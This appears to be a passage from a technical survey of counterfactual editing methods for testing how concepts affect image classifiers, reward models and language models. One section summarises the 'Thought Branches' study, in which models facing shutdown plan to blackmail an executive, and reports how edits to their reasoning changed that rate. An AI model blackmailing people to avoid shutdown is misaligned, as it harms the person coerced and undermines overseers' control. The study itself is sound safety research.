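| Of the 80 not yet grey, now grey | 32 (40%) | 20 (25%) |

In the first process, getting older makes 12 men lose their grey hair. This is absurd, but we can't rule it out from photographs that show each person at only one age.

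Pan and Bareinboim calculate that every process compatible with these data and this diagram gives a chance between 25% and 50%. The chance is 25% if the 20 people who are already grey all stay grey. It is 50% if they all lose their grey hair, because the 40 grey-haired old men must then all come from the other 80. A tester who assumes that ageing never reverses grey hair can conclude that the chance is 25%, but that assumption comes from her knowledge of hair, not from the photographs.

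Without the diagram, the range is even wider. A hidden factor might influence both age and hair colour, while neither affects the other. The photographs could then look the same as before, but making the man older would never turn his hair grey.

Features that nobody has labelled cause the same problem. Suppose that at every age, half of people smile. Age may have no effect on smiling, or growing old may make every smiling person stop and everyone else start. The proportion of people who smile is the same in both cases, but editing a photograph of a particular man to make him look old should change whether he smiles only in the second case.

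Pan and Bareinboim prove that observed images and their labels almost never determine what the edited images should look like. Adding a causal diagram isn't enough to determine the whole image, but it can determine particular features, such as the man's gender.

### A weaker guarantee

Since the exact answer can't be determined, Pan and Bareinboim propose a weaker standard, *counterfactual consistency*. The user chooses the features she cares about. An image generator meets the standard if it reproduces the observed images and labels, and its edits change the chosen features with probabilities within the range that the data and diagram allow.

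If the user cares only about age and gender, a generator can pass as long as it never changes the gender, whatever it does to the hair. If she also cares about hair, 25% to 50% of edits to young men without grey hair must turn their hair grey. A generator that does this 30% of the time passes, even if the true figure is 40%, but one that never does it fails. Pan and Bareinboim prove that any generator meets the standard if it has the correct causal diagram built in and fits the observed data exactly.

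They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, coloured red or green, some with a blue bar across the top. The digit and the colour were correlated, but neither influenced the other. Both influenced whether there was a bar. According to the diagram and the data, changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should leave it red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. Their generator stayed within the allowed range in all four runs, and the three they compared it with did not. One of those often changed the colour and hardly ever removed the bar, while another kept both the colour and the bar. Keeping all other features fixed is right when the edited concept doesn't affect them. The bar affects neither the digit nor the colour, so this last generator did succeed at removing the bar from a green 1.

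The guarantee covers proportions over many edits, so a tester can't use it to decide whether one particular man's hair should be grey. It also requires the generator to fit the data perfectly, which real generators do only approximately.

Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, extend the approach to edits that follow a text prompt. They use Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, without retraining it. In their example, a woman stands in a sunny garden and the user asks for rain. Her pose should stay the same, and so should her age, even if the rainy pictures in the training data mostly show young women. But she should probably now have an umbrella.

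The method needs labels for the weather and any features that confound it, in this case age, but not for the umbrella. The guarantee about how often a feature changes covers only direct effects of the edited concept, and only if the concept doesn't affect the feature's other causes. The umbrella meets both conditions because it depends only on weather and age. The diagram is still open to question, since a woman who puts up an umbrella has to move her arm, which changes her pose.

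### Putting the three steps into a diffusion model

Rasal and colleagues and *Causal-Adapter* (2026) both carry out all three steps with diffusion models. They first run the model backwards from the photograph to the noise that would regenerate it, much as LANCE does. Then they change the chosen feature and update any features it affects. Finally, they generate a new image from the same noise and the updated features.

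The recovered noise mainly captures the picture's structure, so the edited face may no longer look like the same person. Rasal and colleagues therefore add *semantic abduction*, in which a second network compresses the photograph into a list of numbers that describe its general content. These numbers stay fixed while the diffusion model generates the new image. They also vary how strongly the model follows the requested features, using a setting like the one that Penzel and Denzler raise step by step.

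The table shows their results for adding or removing glasses in photographs of celebrities. A classifier judged whether the edit worked, with 100 as a perfect score. The last column measures how different the person looks after the edit, where zero means no difference.

| What the first step recovers | Strength setting | Success of the edit | Change in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | None | 94.1 | 0.119 |
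| Noise only | 2 | 99.1 | 0.171 |
| Noise only | 3 | 99.3 | 0.197 |
| Noise and summary | None | 93.3 | 0.077 |
| Noise and summary | Four stronger settings | 95.8–97.7 | 0.096–0.114 |

Raising the strength makes the edit more reliable but alters the person more. Some change is unavoidable, since glasses cover part of the face. With the summary and a stronger setting, the edits worked more often and altered the person less than with noise alone at no added strength. However, undoing the edits made with noise alone restored the original photograph more closely.

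A preservation score means little unless the edits also work. In a test on handwritten digits, an earlier method called DiffSCM came closest to restoring the original images, but only 17% of its edits produced the intended digit.

Some mammograms show circular or triangular skin markers, which cancer classifiers can mistake for signs of disease. Rasal and colleagues removed about 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles while holding breast density and cancer status fixed. A tester could run a classifier on the mammograms before and after the removal to see whether it relies on the markers.

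Causal-Adapter leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and trains a smaller network alongside it. It also learns an equation that predicts each feature from its causes. The researchers tested it on simulated pendulums, celebrity faces and brain scans. In the causal diagram for one set of faces, age and gender influence beards and baldness. When a simpler version added a beard to a woman, it also made her face more masculine. The full version produced a woman with a beard, as the diagram requires, because no arrow runs from beard to gender.

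An optional setting that confines each edit to the relevant part of the picture involves the same trade-off. It reduced a measure of unintended change from 0.310 to 0.301, but the success score fell from 58.8 to 51.4 for baldness and from 52.1 to 48.2 for beards. Even without this setting, the scores for age, beards and baldness were all below 60 out of 100. Mistakes by the classifiers that judged the edits may account for part of this, but a tester shouldn't assume an edit worked just because the system has the right diagram.

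### Answers that need no edited image

A tester can sometimes answer a counterfactual question about a model without editing any images, using only a record of past images, their features and the model's predictions. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) work out when this is possible in *From Black-box to Causal-box*.

The main example is a model that predicts whether people will find a face attractive. The features are gender, smiling and high cheekbones, and smiling raises the cheekbones. The question is what the model would predict for a smiling person if they weren't smiling.

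The record never determines the answer for a model that works directly from pixels. It can for a model that first identifies named features and then predicts from those features alone. Hwang and colleagues prove that the record is enough exactly when the edited feature doesn't affect any other feature the model uses. It is therefore enough for a model that uses smiling and gender, but not for one that also uses cheekbones.

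Suppose a model predicts "attractive" for anyone who smiles or has high cheekbones. If a smiling man with high cheekbones were not smiling, the model would still predict "attractive" only if his cheekbones were still high. Hwang and colleagues describe two processes that match the same data, but the chance that his cheekbones would still be high is 30% in one and 50% in the other.

For a model that uses only smiling and gender, the calculation is simple:

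P(attractive if not smiling | image) = Σ P(attractive | not smiling, gender) × P(gender | image)

The sum is over the possible genders. If the system is 90% sure that the image shows a woman, and the model gives non-smiling women a probability of 0.6 and non-smiling men 0.4, the sum is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

Restricting the features a model uses can make it less accurate. In a test on coloured digits with bars, the model that used the digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but estimates of how it would respond to a different digit were far off because the digit influences the bar. Without the bar, the estimates were correct but the model was less accurate. To choose the features, a developer needs to know only what is downstream of the concept she wants to ask about, not the whole diagram.

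Hwang and colleagues' negative result for models that work from pixels assumes that nobody can run the model on new images, so it does not rule out black-box testing. In their proof, the answer depends on how the model responds to each possible edited image and how likely each image is to be the right one. A tester with black-box access can find out the model's responses by querying it.

But no query can show which edited image is the right one, such as whether a particular man would have gone grey with age.

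### When nobody agrees on the diagram

These methods need a diagram, but auditors seldom have one that everyone accepts. The developer of a hiring tool, its regulator and the people it rejects may all draw different arrows. If the developer chooses the diagram, it can pick the one that makes the tool look best. Bjøru and colleagues had a language model choose the arrows, which avoids that conflict of interest, but the arrows may still be wrong.

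An auditor can respond by reporting the results under several diagrams. Suppose a hiring tool scores photographs of applicants and gives a young man with brown hair 70 points. The auditor makes him older in four ways, with brown or grey hair and with or without glasses. Without glasses, he scores 66 with brown hair and 58 with grey hair. Glasses add 15 points in either case. Assume his chance of going grey is 25% to 50% if age affects hair, and his chance of needing glasses is 60% if age affects eyesight.

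| Features that age influences | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Neither hair nor glasses | −4 |
| Hair | −6 to −8 |
| Hair and glasses | +1 to +3 |

The auditor should look for better evidence about glasses first, because that dispute determines whether there is a penalty at all, while the dispute over hair affects only its size. All three rows use the same five queries (the original photograph and four edited ones), since the diagrams change only how much weight each edited photograph gets.

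The number of possible diagrams grows quickly with the number of features. Five features allow 29,281 diagrams in which no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. But much of the disagreement is about which of the other four features are downstream of the edited one, and there are only 16 possible sets of downstream features. The remaining arrows can still affect the probabilities, and the auditor may leave out the correct diagram.

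An experiment with *Causal-Adapter* gives some idea of how much a mistake in the diagram matters. It used pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow, so the correct result of every edit could be calculated. The researchers moved the light, which should change the shadow but not the pendulum, and measured the average errors with no diagram, with a diagram containing an incorrect arrow, and with the correct diagram.

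| Diagram | Error in the shadow's length | Error in the pendulum's angle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.183 |
| Incorrect | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| Correct | 0.051 | 0.035 |

The incorrect diagram doubled the error in the shadow's length but hardly affected the pendulum's angle, and it was still much better than no diagram. The system can switch diagrams without retraining the image generator, so it is practical to compare several. An auditor can make the same comparison with photographs of real people, but she has no correct answer to check the results against.

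## How errors in the edits distort the result, and how to correct them

A causal diagram shows which features an edit should change, but the editor may fail to change them or may also change others. Suppose a model scores letters from loan applicants out of 100, and a formal tone adds 4 points. A tester takes 100 informal letters, has an editor make them formal, and subtracts the old scores from the new ones. Four kinds of error can make her result differ from the true 4 points.

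| Error | Example | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| The target did not change | 25 of the 100 letters are still informal | +3 |
| Something else changed | The editor drops the applicant's reason for borrowing, which costs 5 points | −1 |
| The edit left traces of the editor | Every new letter has a language model's smooth phrasing, which adds 2 points | +6 |
| The edited letter is unlike anything the model normally sees | Stiff legal phrases now surround slang and emoji | Too high or too low |

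Edits that fail or only partly succeed usually pull the estimate towards zero. Edits that overdo the change, for example by making the letters pompous, can push it away from zero. If an edit also changes something else, that change adds its own effect, which can be positive or negative. An edit that produces an unfamiliar input can also push the estimate in either direction, because the model may ignore the odd passage or react to its oddness.

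The direction of the error from traces depends on which letter the editor rewrote. If the tester starts with formal letters and makes them informal, she subtracts a rewritten letter's score from an original letter's score. The 2 points for smooth phrasing then reduce the measured effect from +4 to +2. Unlike most unintended changes, traces come with every edit, so the tester can try to cancel them by comparing two letters that both have them.

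### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. If the reward model gives extra points for length, for example, the language model may learn to write long answers.

For each answer, a language model makes a rewrite with the opposite value of the concept, then rewrites the result to restore the original value. The tester compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. Let R be the reward model's score, Re(y, 1) a rewrite of answer y that has the concept, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. The effect for one answer is:

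If y has the concept: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If y lacks the concept: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The estimate is the average over all the answers. In an invented example, the concept adds 0.03 to the score, and any rewritten text gains 0.05 because it is more polished.

| Version | Has the concept? | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | | 0.60 |
| Rewrite | No | 0.60 − 0.03 + 0.05 | 0.62 |
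| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | 0.60 + 0.05 | 0.65 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives 0.60 − 0.62 = −0.02, which has the wrong sign. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.65 − 0.62 = +0.03, the true effect.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, and gets more precise with more answers, under two main assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the concept. The second is that the effects of these changes and of the concept on the score add together. The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model gives higher scores to a formal tone only in text without typos. If the rewriter corrects all typos, the method then measures the effect of formality in clean text, which may differ from its effect in the originals. The researchers present the proof as showing only that the method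 can work under some conditions.

The next table shows what happens to the example when the polish behaves differently. An answer without the concept starts at 0.57.

| Gain from polish | Estimate if the original has the concept | Estimate if it lacks the concept | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 after any rewrite | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 after one rewrite, 0.07 after two | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
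| 0.07 when adding the concept, 0.05 when removing it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If polish builds up with each rewrite, the errors cancel as long as half the answers have the concept. No mix of answers makes them cancel if the amount of polish depends on the direction of the edit. This could easily happen if a rewriter polishes answers more when making them helpful than when making them unhelpful. Rewriting twice also can't correct for an editor that makes a restaurant review's tone warmer whenever it changes the review to describe better service.

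A tester can make just one rewrite per answer by using equal numbers of answers with and without the concept, but only if both groups gain equally from polishing. In the first row of the table, single rewrites would give −0.02 for one group and +0.08 for the other, which average to the correct 0.03.

Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter shouldn't affect it, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. The rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected typos without being asked. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, which gives an effect of −2.0 for this review. The double-rewrite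 estimate compares the two rewrites, which gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

This experiment suits the method because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever letter the review has to start with. A second experiment measured how a review's length affects a classifier that judges whether reviews are positive. The researchers chose samples in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive, and the simple difference in averages rose sharply. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, though only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. The second rewrite therefore made much less difference here than in the typo experiment.

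The researchers also applied the method to leading reward models, where nobody knows the true effects. The effect of length was much smaller than the difference in average scores between long and short answers. Some of the reported preference for long answers may therefore come from the data used to measure it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

A second rewrite can also change what is being measured. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data is labelled as negative but begins "Alright. One great example of a seafood soup is the bouillabaisse". Rewriting it as positive barely changed its score, from 0.100 to 0.102. Rewriting that version as negative produced "a disappointing example", which scored 0.051. Comparing the mildly positive original with the very positive rewrite gives an effect of 0.002, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.052 because the second one is actually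 negative. Reber and colleagues found similar problems with neutral questions, such as one about folding clothes whose rewrite included the phrase "frustratingly square". They advise using only data in which the concept is well defined.

### Three checks on image edits

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes three checks for image editors. The checks are derived from properties that hold in every structural causal model, so a tester can use them without knowing what the edited image should look like. Let f(x, a, b) be the image the editor returns when asked to give features b to an image x that has features a.

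- **Empty edit:** f(x, a, a) should be the same as x. Setting a feature to the value it already has should change nothing.
- **Reversed edit:** f(f(x, a, b), b, a) should be the same as x. Changing a feature and changing it back should restore the original.
- **Target value:** f(x, a, b) should have features b. This covers every labelled feature, so changing a digit from 3 to 6 should leave its colour alone.

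The target check needs a classifier or program that detects the features in the new image. The other two checks need only a measure of the distance between images. Reversal is a fair test only if the edit destroys no information. Sunglasses hide a person's eyes, so even a perfect editor that sees only the edited photograph could not restore them exactly.

Monteiro and colleagues tried the checks on coloured handwritten digits. One of the editors they tested returns the image unchanged, and another ignores the image and draws a new digit with the requested features.

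| Editor | Distance after an empty edit | Distance after changing the digit and back | Correct digit after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the image | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |
| GAN (another type of image generator) | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% |

An editor that does nothing gets perfect scores on two of the three checks. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that the checks can identify the best editor only if one editor does best on all three. Repeating an edit makes small errors easier to see. After ten edits meant to change nothing, the autoencoder's images were at a distance of 17.36 from the originals, almost as far as if it had generated them without using the originals.

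Improving one score often makes another worse. Monteiro and colleagues varied how much information the editor kept from original photographs of faces. When it kept everything, the image after an empty edit was a distance of 3.7 from the original, and the success score for changing smiles was 0.85. When it kept less, the success score rose to 0.93, but the distance rose to 20.9.

Some diffusion models exaggerate the requested features, and *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the empty-edit check for these models on the grounds that it is ill-defined for them. Such a model might widen a smile even when the tester asks it to leave the smile unchanged. In a causal test, this is a reason to run the check, because the same exaggeration may affect the real edits.

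An editor can pass all three checks and still be wrong. For example, an editor that removes people's glasses when it makes them older and puts them back when it makes them younger will pass unless somebody has labelled the glasses. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests making the empty-edit check stricter by comparing the result of changing several features one at a time with the result of changing them all at once. This can reveal edits that interfere with each other, but it may not detect the missing glasses.

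### What the checks show about current editors

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies these checks to two ways of editing images with the same generator. One converts the image to noise and back, as LANCE and Causal-Adapter do. The other changes the image directly, using the difference between the generator's predictions for the old and new features. The task was to enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain, in 273 images from brain scans of 91 people.

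| | Through noise | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested enlargement delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance after an empty edit | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Distance after a reversed edit | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Images with an unstable result | 15 | 0 |

Neither method produced the full intended change. If a disease classifier responds in proportion to ventricle volume, a tester who assumes the edits worked fully will measure 82% of the true effect with one method and 47% with the other. She can correct for this by measuring the ventricles in each edited image and dividing the change in the classifier's output by the actual change in volume. She can't correct this way for the other changes that the reversed edit reveals, so the direct method may be the better choice for a causal test even though it produces less of the intended change.

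Leaving other features alone can be harder than changing the target. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) compares several editors that change the volume of one brain region at a time. For four of the regions, all the editors made larger errors in the features they should have left alone than in the region they were editing.

In their tests on celebrity faces, Vishnubhatla and colleagues also graded unedited photographs as if they were edits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unedited photographs scored 0.35 for changing a person's gender, presumably because the classifier misjudged some of them. An editor's success score should therefore be compared with the score for unedited photographs. One direct editor scored only 0.04 for baldness, so the researchers left its excellent preservation score out of their ranking.

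They also found that a generator they had trained from scratch often produced similar faces for different people. Neither score detects this failure, because the faces had the requested feature and their distances from the originals looked normal. A tester can detect it by comparing the edited images with each other.

### When the grader shares the editor's biases

The target check is only as reliable as the classifier that reads the features. Suppose most of the bald people in a set of photographs are old. An editing model trained on these photographs may respond to a request for baldness by thinning the hair slightly and adding wrinkles. A classifier trained on the same photographs may also use wrinkles to detect baldness, so the edit passes the check. The tester then runs her own model on the edited photographs and mistakes its reaction to the wrinkles for a reaction to baldness.

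Monteiro and colleagues measured how much biased training data harms the grader. They trained one set of graders on digits whose colours were unrelated to their shapes, and another on data where each digit usually had its own colour. The biased data lowered the accuracy of reading digits from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling that data to weaken the link between digit and colour raised accuracy to 96.7%. The biased graders' scores put the editors in nearly the same order, so they may still help a tester choose an editor, but they may be less reliable for estimating how many edits failed.

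The problem is worse if developers train the editor to produce images that a classifier labels as intended. *Causal-Adapter* compares its editor with an older one trained this way. The older editor scored higher for changing age (65.4 against 58.5) and baldness (61.1 against 58.8), but its images contained artefacts that reflected the classifier's biases. In Vishnubhatla and colleagues' comparison, the same type of editor scored only 24.6 for age and 12.2 for baldness on the same scale, and it often changed the whole picture's contrast instead of the requested feature. The two studies may have trained it differently, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap between their scores.

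*CounterFlow* (2026) uses the same classifier to generate its edits and to check whether they reach the intended class. This suits its purpose, which is to explain that classifier. But an edit can change the classifier's answer from 3 to 8 without making the image look like an 8 to a person, so a high success rate doesn't show that the edits changed the concept.

A tester can reduce the circularity by using a grader trained on different data, preferably data in which the concept is not correlated with the features the editor tends to change. For some features, such as brightness or length, a short program can replace the trained grader. The tester should not use the tested model's output to decide which edits to keep, because discarding edits that didn't change the output removes evidence that the concept has no effect.

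### Edits that don't fit their context

An edit can express the right concept and still have little effect because it doesn't fit the text around it. The best evidence for this comes from edits to the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A tester can insert a sentence into this reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether its decision changes.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited models' reasoning in a test scenario where an AI system that handles a company's email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond by planning to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models' reasoning, or from the same model's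 reasoning in other runs. They also had the model continue its own reasoning from the chosen point many times, and kept continuations that expressed the intended meaning.

The handwritten and transplanted sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The sentences the model had produced in that context had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, about whistleblowing, and when the researchers inserted sentences at random points instead of the most influential points.

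Even the sentences from other runs of the same model had little effect. These were in the model's own style, so unfamiliarity can't explain the result. A poor fit with the surrounding reasoning is a more likely explanation, but the sentences may also have differed in content. A doubt that arises from a particular plan can be more relevant to that plan than a general "I'm not sure". The immediate reactions also differed less than the final decisions. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24% to 28% of the handwritten and transplanted sentences and 11% of those it had produced in context. But it changed its plan at similar rates, after 62% to 65% of the handwritten and transplanted sentences and 67% of those produced in context.

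Resampling doesn't make every effect large. Sentences about self-preservation, such as the model stating that it must survive, had almost no effect on blackmail whichever way the researchers inserted them. A tester who had tried only handwritten sentences would have found that doubt hardly mattered either.

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning can fail to remove its content, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured effects using only the runs in which the deleted content never returned. By this measure, sentences that form a plan had much more influence than sentences about self-preservation. Part of this difference may come from how they selected the runs. If the model never again mentions a plan to blackmail someone, it may have decided against blackmail for some other reason.

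These experiments edited the model's reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about edits to letters and photographs. Unnatural edits weakened the effects here, but unnatural edits to an input, such as adding the phrase "male Director" to a résumé, could also strengthen them. A tester can't have the model write an applicant's résumé, but she can use wording that real applicants use. If a realistic edit and an awkward one give different results, she should trust the realistic one more.

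### Control edits

A control edit is one that should have no effect on the tested model's output, so any effect it does have shows how much the editing itself distorts the result. The first-letter test by Reber and colleagues is a good example, because the rewriter has to change the text but the change shouldn't affect the output.

Suppose changing an applicant's gender lowers a résumé's score by 3 points on average, and a control rewrite that leaves gender alone lowers it by 2. If the control disturbs the résumé in the same way as the gender edit, only about 1 point comes from gender. The tester should also compare how often decisions change, since opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If the decision changes in 5% of pairs after a control edit and in 6% after a gender edit, she can't count all of the 6% as discrimination.

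The control has to alter the input about as much as the real edit does, and LANCE's redrawn photographs did not alter it enough. Asking a language model to rewrite a résumé without changing anything may fail in the same way, because the model may return the text almost word for word. A safer control is a specific but irrelevant change of similar size, such as rewording the description of a hobby. For an image, the editor can change a region of the same size that doesn't contain the concept.

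Control edits can reveal the effects of polish, blur or unusual phrasing, because these are likely to appear in any edit. But if an editor adds wrinkles whenever it makes someone bald, control edits can't reveal the error, because the wrinkles come only with the target concept. Somebody has to look at the edited inputs to find errors of this kind.

### Checking by people

Reber and colleagues read samples of their rewrites and revised the instructions when they found problems. For example, the rewriter sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to. They found that reading samples works well for checking whether the target concept changed, but less well for noticing changes in grammar or tone. They accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

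What checkers notice depends on what they are asked. If a tester asks only whether the new review describes good service, they have no reason to mention that a complaint about prices has disappeared. She can instead show them both versions in random order and ask them to list every difference. She can also ask which version was edited. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the edits contain visible traces or look unnatural. A language model can check many more pairs than people can, as in the acceptance tests for edited texts and the quality filter in the automated search for biases, but it may miss the same things as the editor.

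Even if people find no faults in a small sample of 50 randomly chosen pairs, about 6% of all the edits could still be faulty. If the concept seems to change the model's decision in only 3% of pairs, faulty edits could account for all of those changes. The tester should therefore start with the pairs where the decision changed, add the same number where it didn't, and have people check them all without knowing which are which. If faults are much more common among the pairs where the decision changed, faulty edits are probably causing some of the effect.

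People can also miss differences that affect the model, such as a faint pattern in the pixels of a generated image or slightly longer words in a rewritten letter. Control edits can reveal these differences if they contain the same traces, so a tester needs both human checks and control edits.

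## Measuring a concept's effect without editing, and how the methods compare

Every editor makes mistakes, and checks don't catch them all. Some researchers therefore measure a concept's effect without rewriting the input.

| Method | What the tester uses | Access to the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Two existing texts that differ in the concept and are otherwise similar | Submitting inputs |
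| Erasure | One text, with the concept removed from the model's internal activations | Internals |
| Steering | One text, with the activations shifted to contain more or less of the concept | Usually internals |
| Causal discovery | Correlations between labelled features and the model's outputs | A record of past outputs |

### Matching

To measure the effect of gender on résumé scores, a tester can take a woman's résumé, search a collection for the most similar résumé from a man, and run the model on both. Suppose both résumés list a master's degree and eight years of experience, and the model gives the woman's a 62 and the man's a 66. The estimated effect of being a man is then +4 points.

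Neither résumé contains traces of an editor, but the two can differ in anything the search ignored. If the man also mentions managing a large team, and this adds 3 points, only 1 point comes from gender. Averaging over many pairs removes such differences if they are random, but not if men in the collection mention managing teams more often than women do. Matching also works badly when the collection contains no similar text with the other value.

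The result depends on what counts as similar, and Toker and colleagues compare five definitions. Two use small classifiers to label the concepts in every text, then look for a text that differs in the target concept and agrees on the rest. The other three use *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent texts, and look for the text with the most similar numbers. The first of these uses a network built for comparing sentences, the second a general language model, and the third a language model trained on the task itself, such as judging applicants. All five methods use the three best matches.

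### Erasing a concept from the model's activations

A language model converts a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it answers. Erasure removes the concept from these numbers without changing the text. The best-known method is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no weighted sum of them can separate texts that have the concept from texts that don't. In the simplest case, where the concept is a patient's dizziness and it affects only one activation, LEACE gives that activation the same value for every text. The tester then compares the model's output with and without the change.

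This assumes that the model stores the concept in a form that a weighted sum can detect. If the model also stores the concept in a more complicated form, it may still use the concept after erasure. LEACE can also remove too much. If dizzy patients in the data are usually sensitive to light, some of the activations that predict dizziness will represent sensitivity to light, and erasing dizziness will remove part of that too.

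Erasure can also test fewer kinds of change than editing. A tester can erase a symptom, but she can't erase "woman" to get "man", because neither value means that gender is absent. Even for a symptom, a model may respond differently when it has no information about whether a patient is dizzy than when its input describes a patient who isn't.

CausaLM (Feder et al., 2021) has a similar aim, but it trains a separate version of the language model without the concept instead of applying a formula to the activations.

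### Steering along a concept direction

Steering shifts the activations instead of removing something from them. In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) proposes a way to keep the shift from affecting other features. The method starts with pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept, such as a polite and a rude version of the same letter. The tester runs both versions through a language model and subtracts one version's activations from the other's. If politeness is a simple feature of the activations, the differences from all the pairs should point in roughly the same direction.

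Suppose that the model used only two numbers, and that three pairs gave the differences (2.0, 0.1), (1.8, −0.1) and (2.2, 0.0). Nearly all the change is in the first number, so that is the politeness direction. In general, a concept may need several directions, and the tester can write the activations h of any text as:

h = Uz + r

Here U contains the concept's directions, z is how far the text lies along each of them, and r is everything else. Steering changes z and keeps r fixed. For example, if a tester reduces a letter's politeness by 2, its activations change from (3, 5) to (1, 5).

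The method still depends on edits because it needs the pairs to find the direction. If the polite versions are always longer, the direction will represent length as well as politeness. Sood therefore suggests four checks:

- A few directions should account for most of the differences between the paired texts.
- Different halves of the pairs should give similar directions.
- Moving along the directions should match people's ratings of the concept.
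- Moving along them should not predict changes in length, topic or other concepts.

If a concept fails, the tester should conclude that this language model doesn't represent it separately enough to isolate. Few methods have such a clear rule for when to give up on a concept, but Sood reports no experiments, so it is unclear how many concepts would pass.

Sood's main interest is how people respond to texts, such as voters' reactions to a campaign message. To test an AI model instead, a tester can shift the model's activations and let it finish its answer, which requires access to its internals. The tester can also have another model turn the shifted activations back into text and give that text to the tested model. This second method needs only black-box access to the tested model, but it is another form of editing. Sood accepts that the new text may differ in other ways.

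Sood also explains how to estimate the effect from existing texts without shifting anything. One program learns to predict the outcome from r, and another learns to predict z from r. The tester then checks whether texts with more of the concept than predicted also have higher outcomes than predicted. If a letter's other features predict a politeness of 2 and a score of 60, but its actual politeness is 3 and its actual score is 64, that letter suggests an effect of 4 points per unit. This works only if r captures everything else that both affects the outcome and is related to politeness, and if there are letters that are alike in r but differ in politeness. The result is the effect of a direction in one language model's activations, which may not be exactly what people mean by politeness.

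### Learning causes from a record of outputs

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, leave the inputs and activations unchanged. They tabulate each image's nameable features and the model's prediction for it. An algorithm called FCI then uses the correlations in the table to identify which features could cause the prediction.

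FCI starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are unrelated, or become unrelated once it takes other variables into account. It then uses the pattern of remaining links to work out the direction of causation where it can. A feature still linked to the prediction is classed as a cause, as a non-cause that shares a hidden common cause with the prediction, or as undetermined from the data. The only background knowledge the researchers add is that a prediction can't affect what is in the image.

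They demonstrate this with simulated pictures of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. Their classifier uses only the bars. Triangles appear in 12% of pictures that have neither a circle nor a horizontal bar, in 33% of those with a circle but no horizontal bar, and in 55% of those with a horizontal bar but no circle. Triangles are therefore correlated with the predictions, although the classifier ignores them. The researchers then withheld the labels for horizontal bars, to imitate a tester who hadn't thought of them.

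FCI still concluded that triangles were not a cause, because circles make triangles more likely but are not correlated with the predictions. If triangles affected the predictions, circles would be correlated with the predictions too. FCI also correctly listed vertical bars as a possible cause and showed that an important feature was missing from the table.

This reasoning assumes that effects never cancel exactly. If triangles raised the prediction and something else about circles lowered it by the same amount, circles would look unrelated to the prediction, and FCI would wrongly rule out triangles as a cause.

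In a test on bird photographs, Sani and colleagues most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as possible causes of a classifier's answers. In a test on chest X-rays, they most consistently identified fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and hazy patches as possible causes of a pneumonia diagnosis. These results are medically plausible, but nobody knows the true causes. The test used only 240 X-rays, so a feature such as a lung nodule may have seemed irrelevant simply because there was too little data to detect its effect.

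The main advantage of this approach is that the tester doesn't need to run the model herself. But someone has to label the features, and the data may not be enough to tell whether a feature is a cause. The approach also identifies possible causes without measuring how large their effects are. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues generated their chains of edited texts because the original texts covered too few combinations of concepts to learn a causal diagram from.

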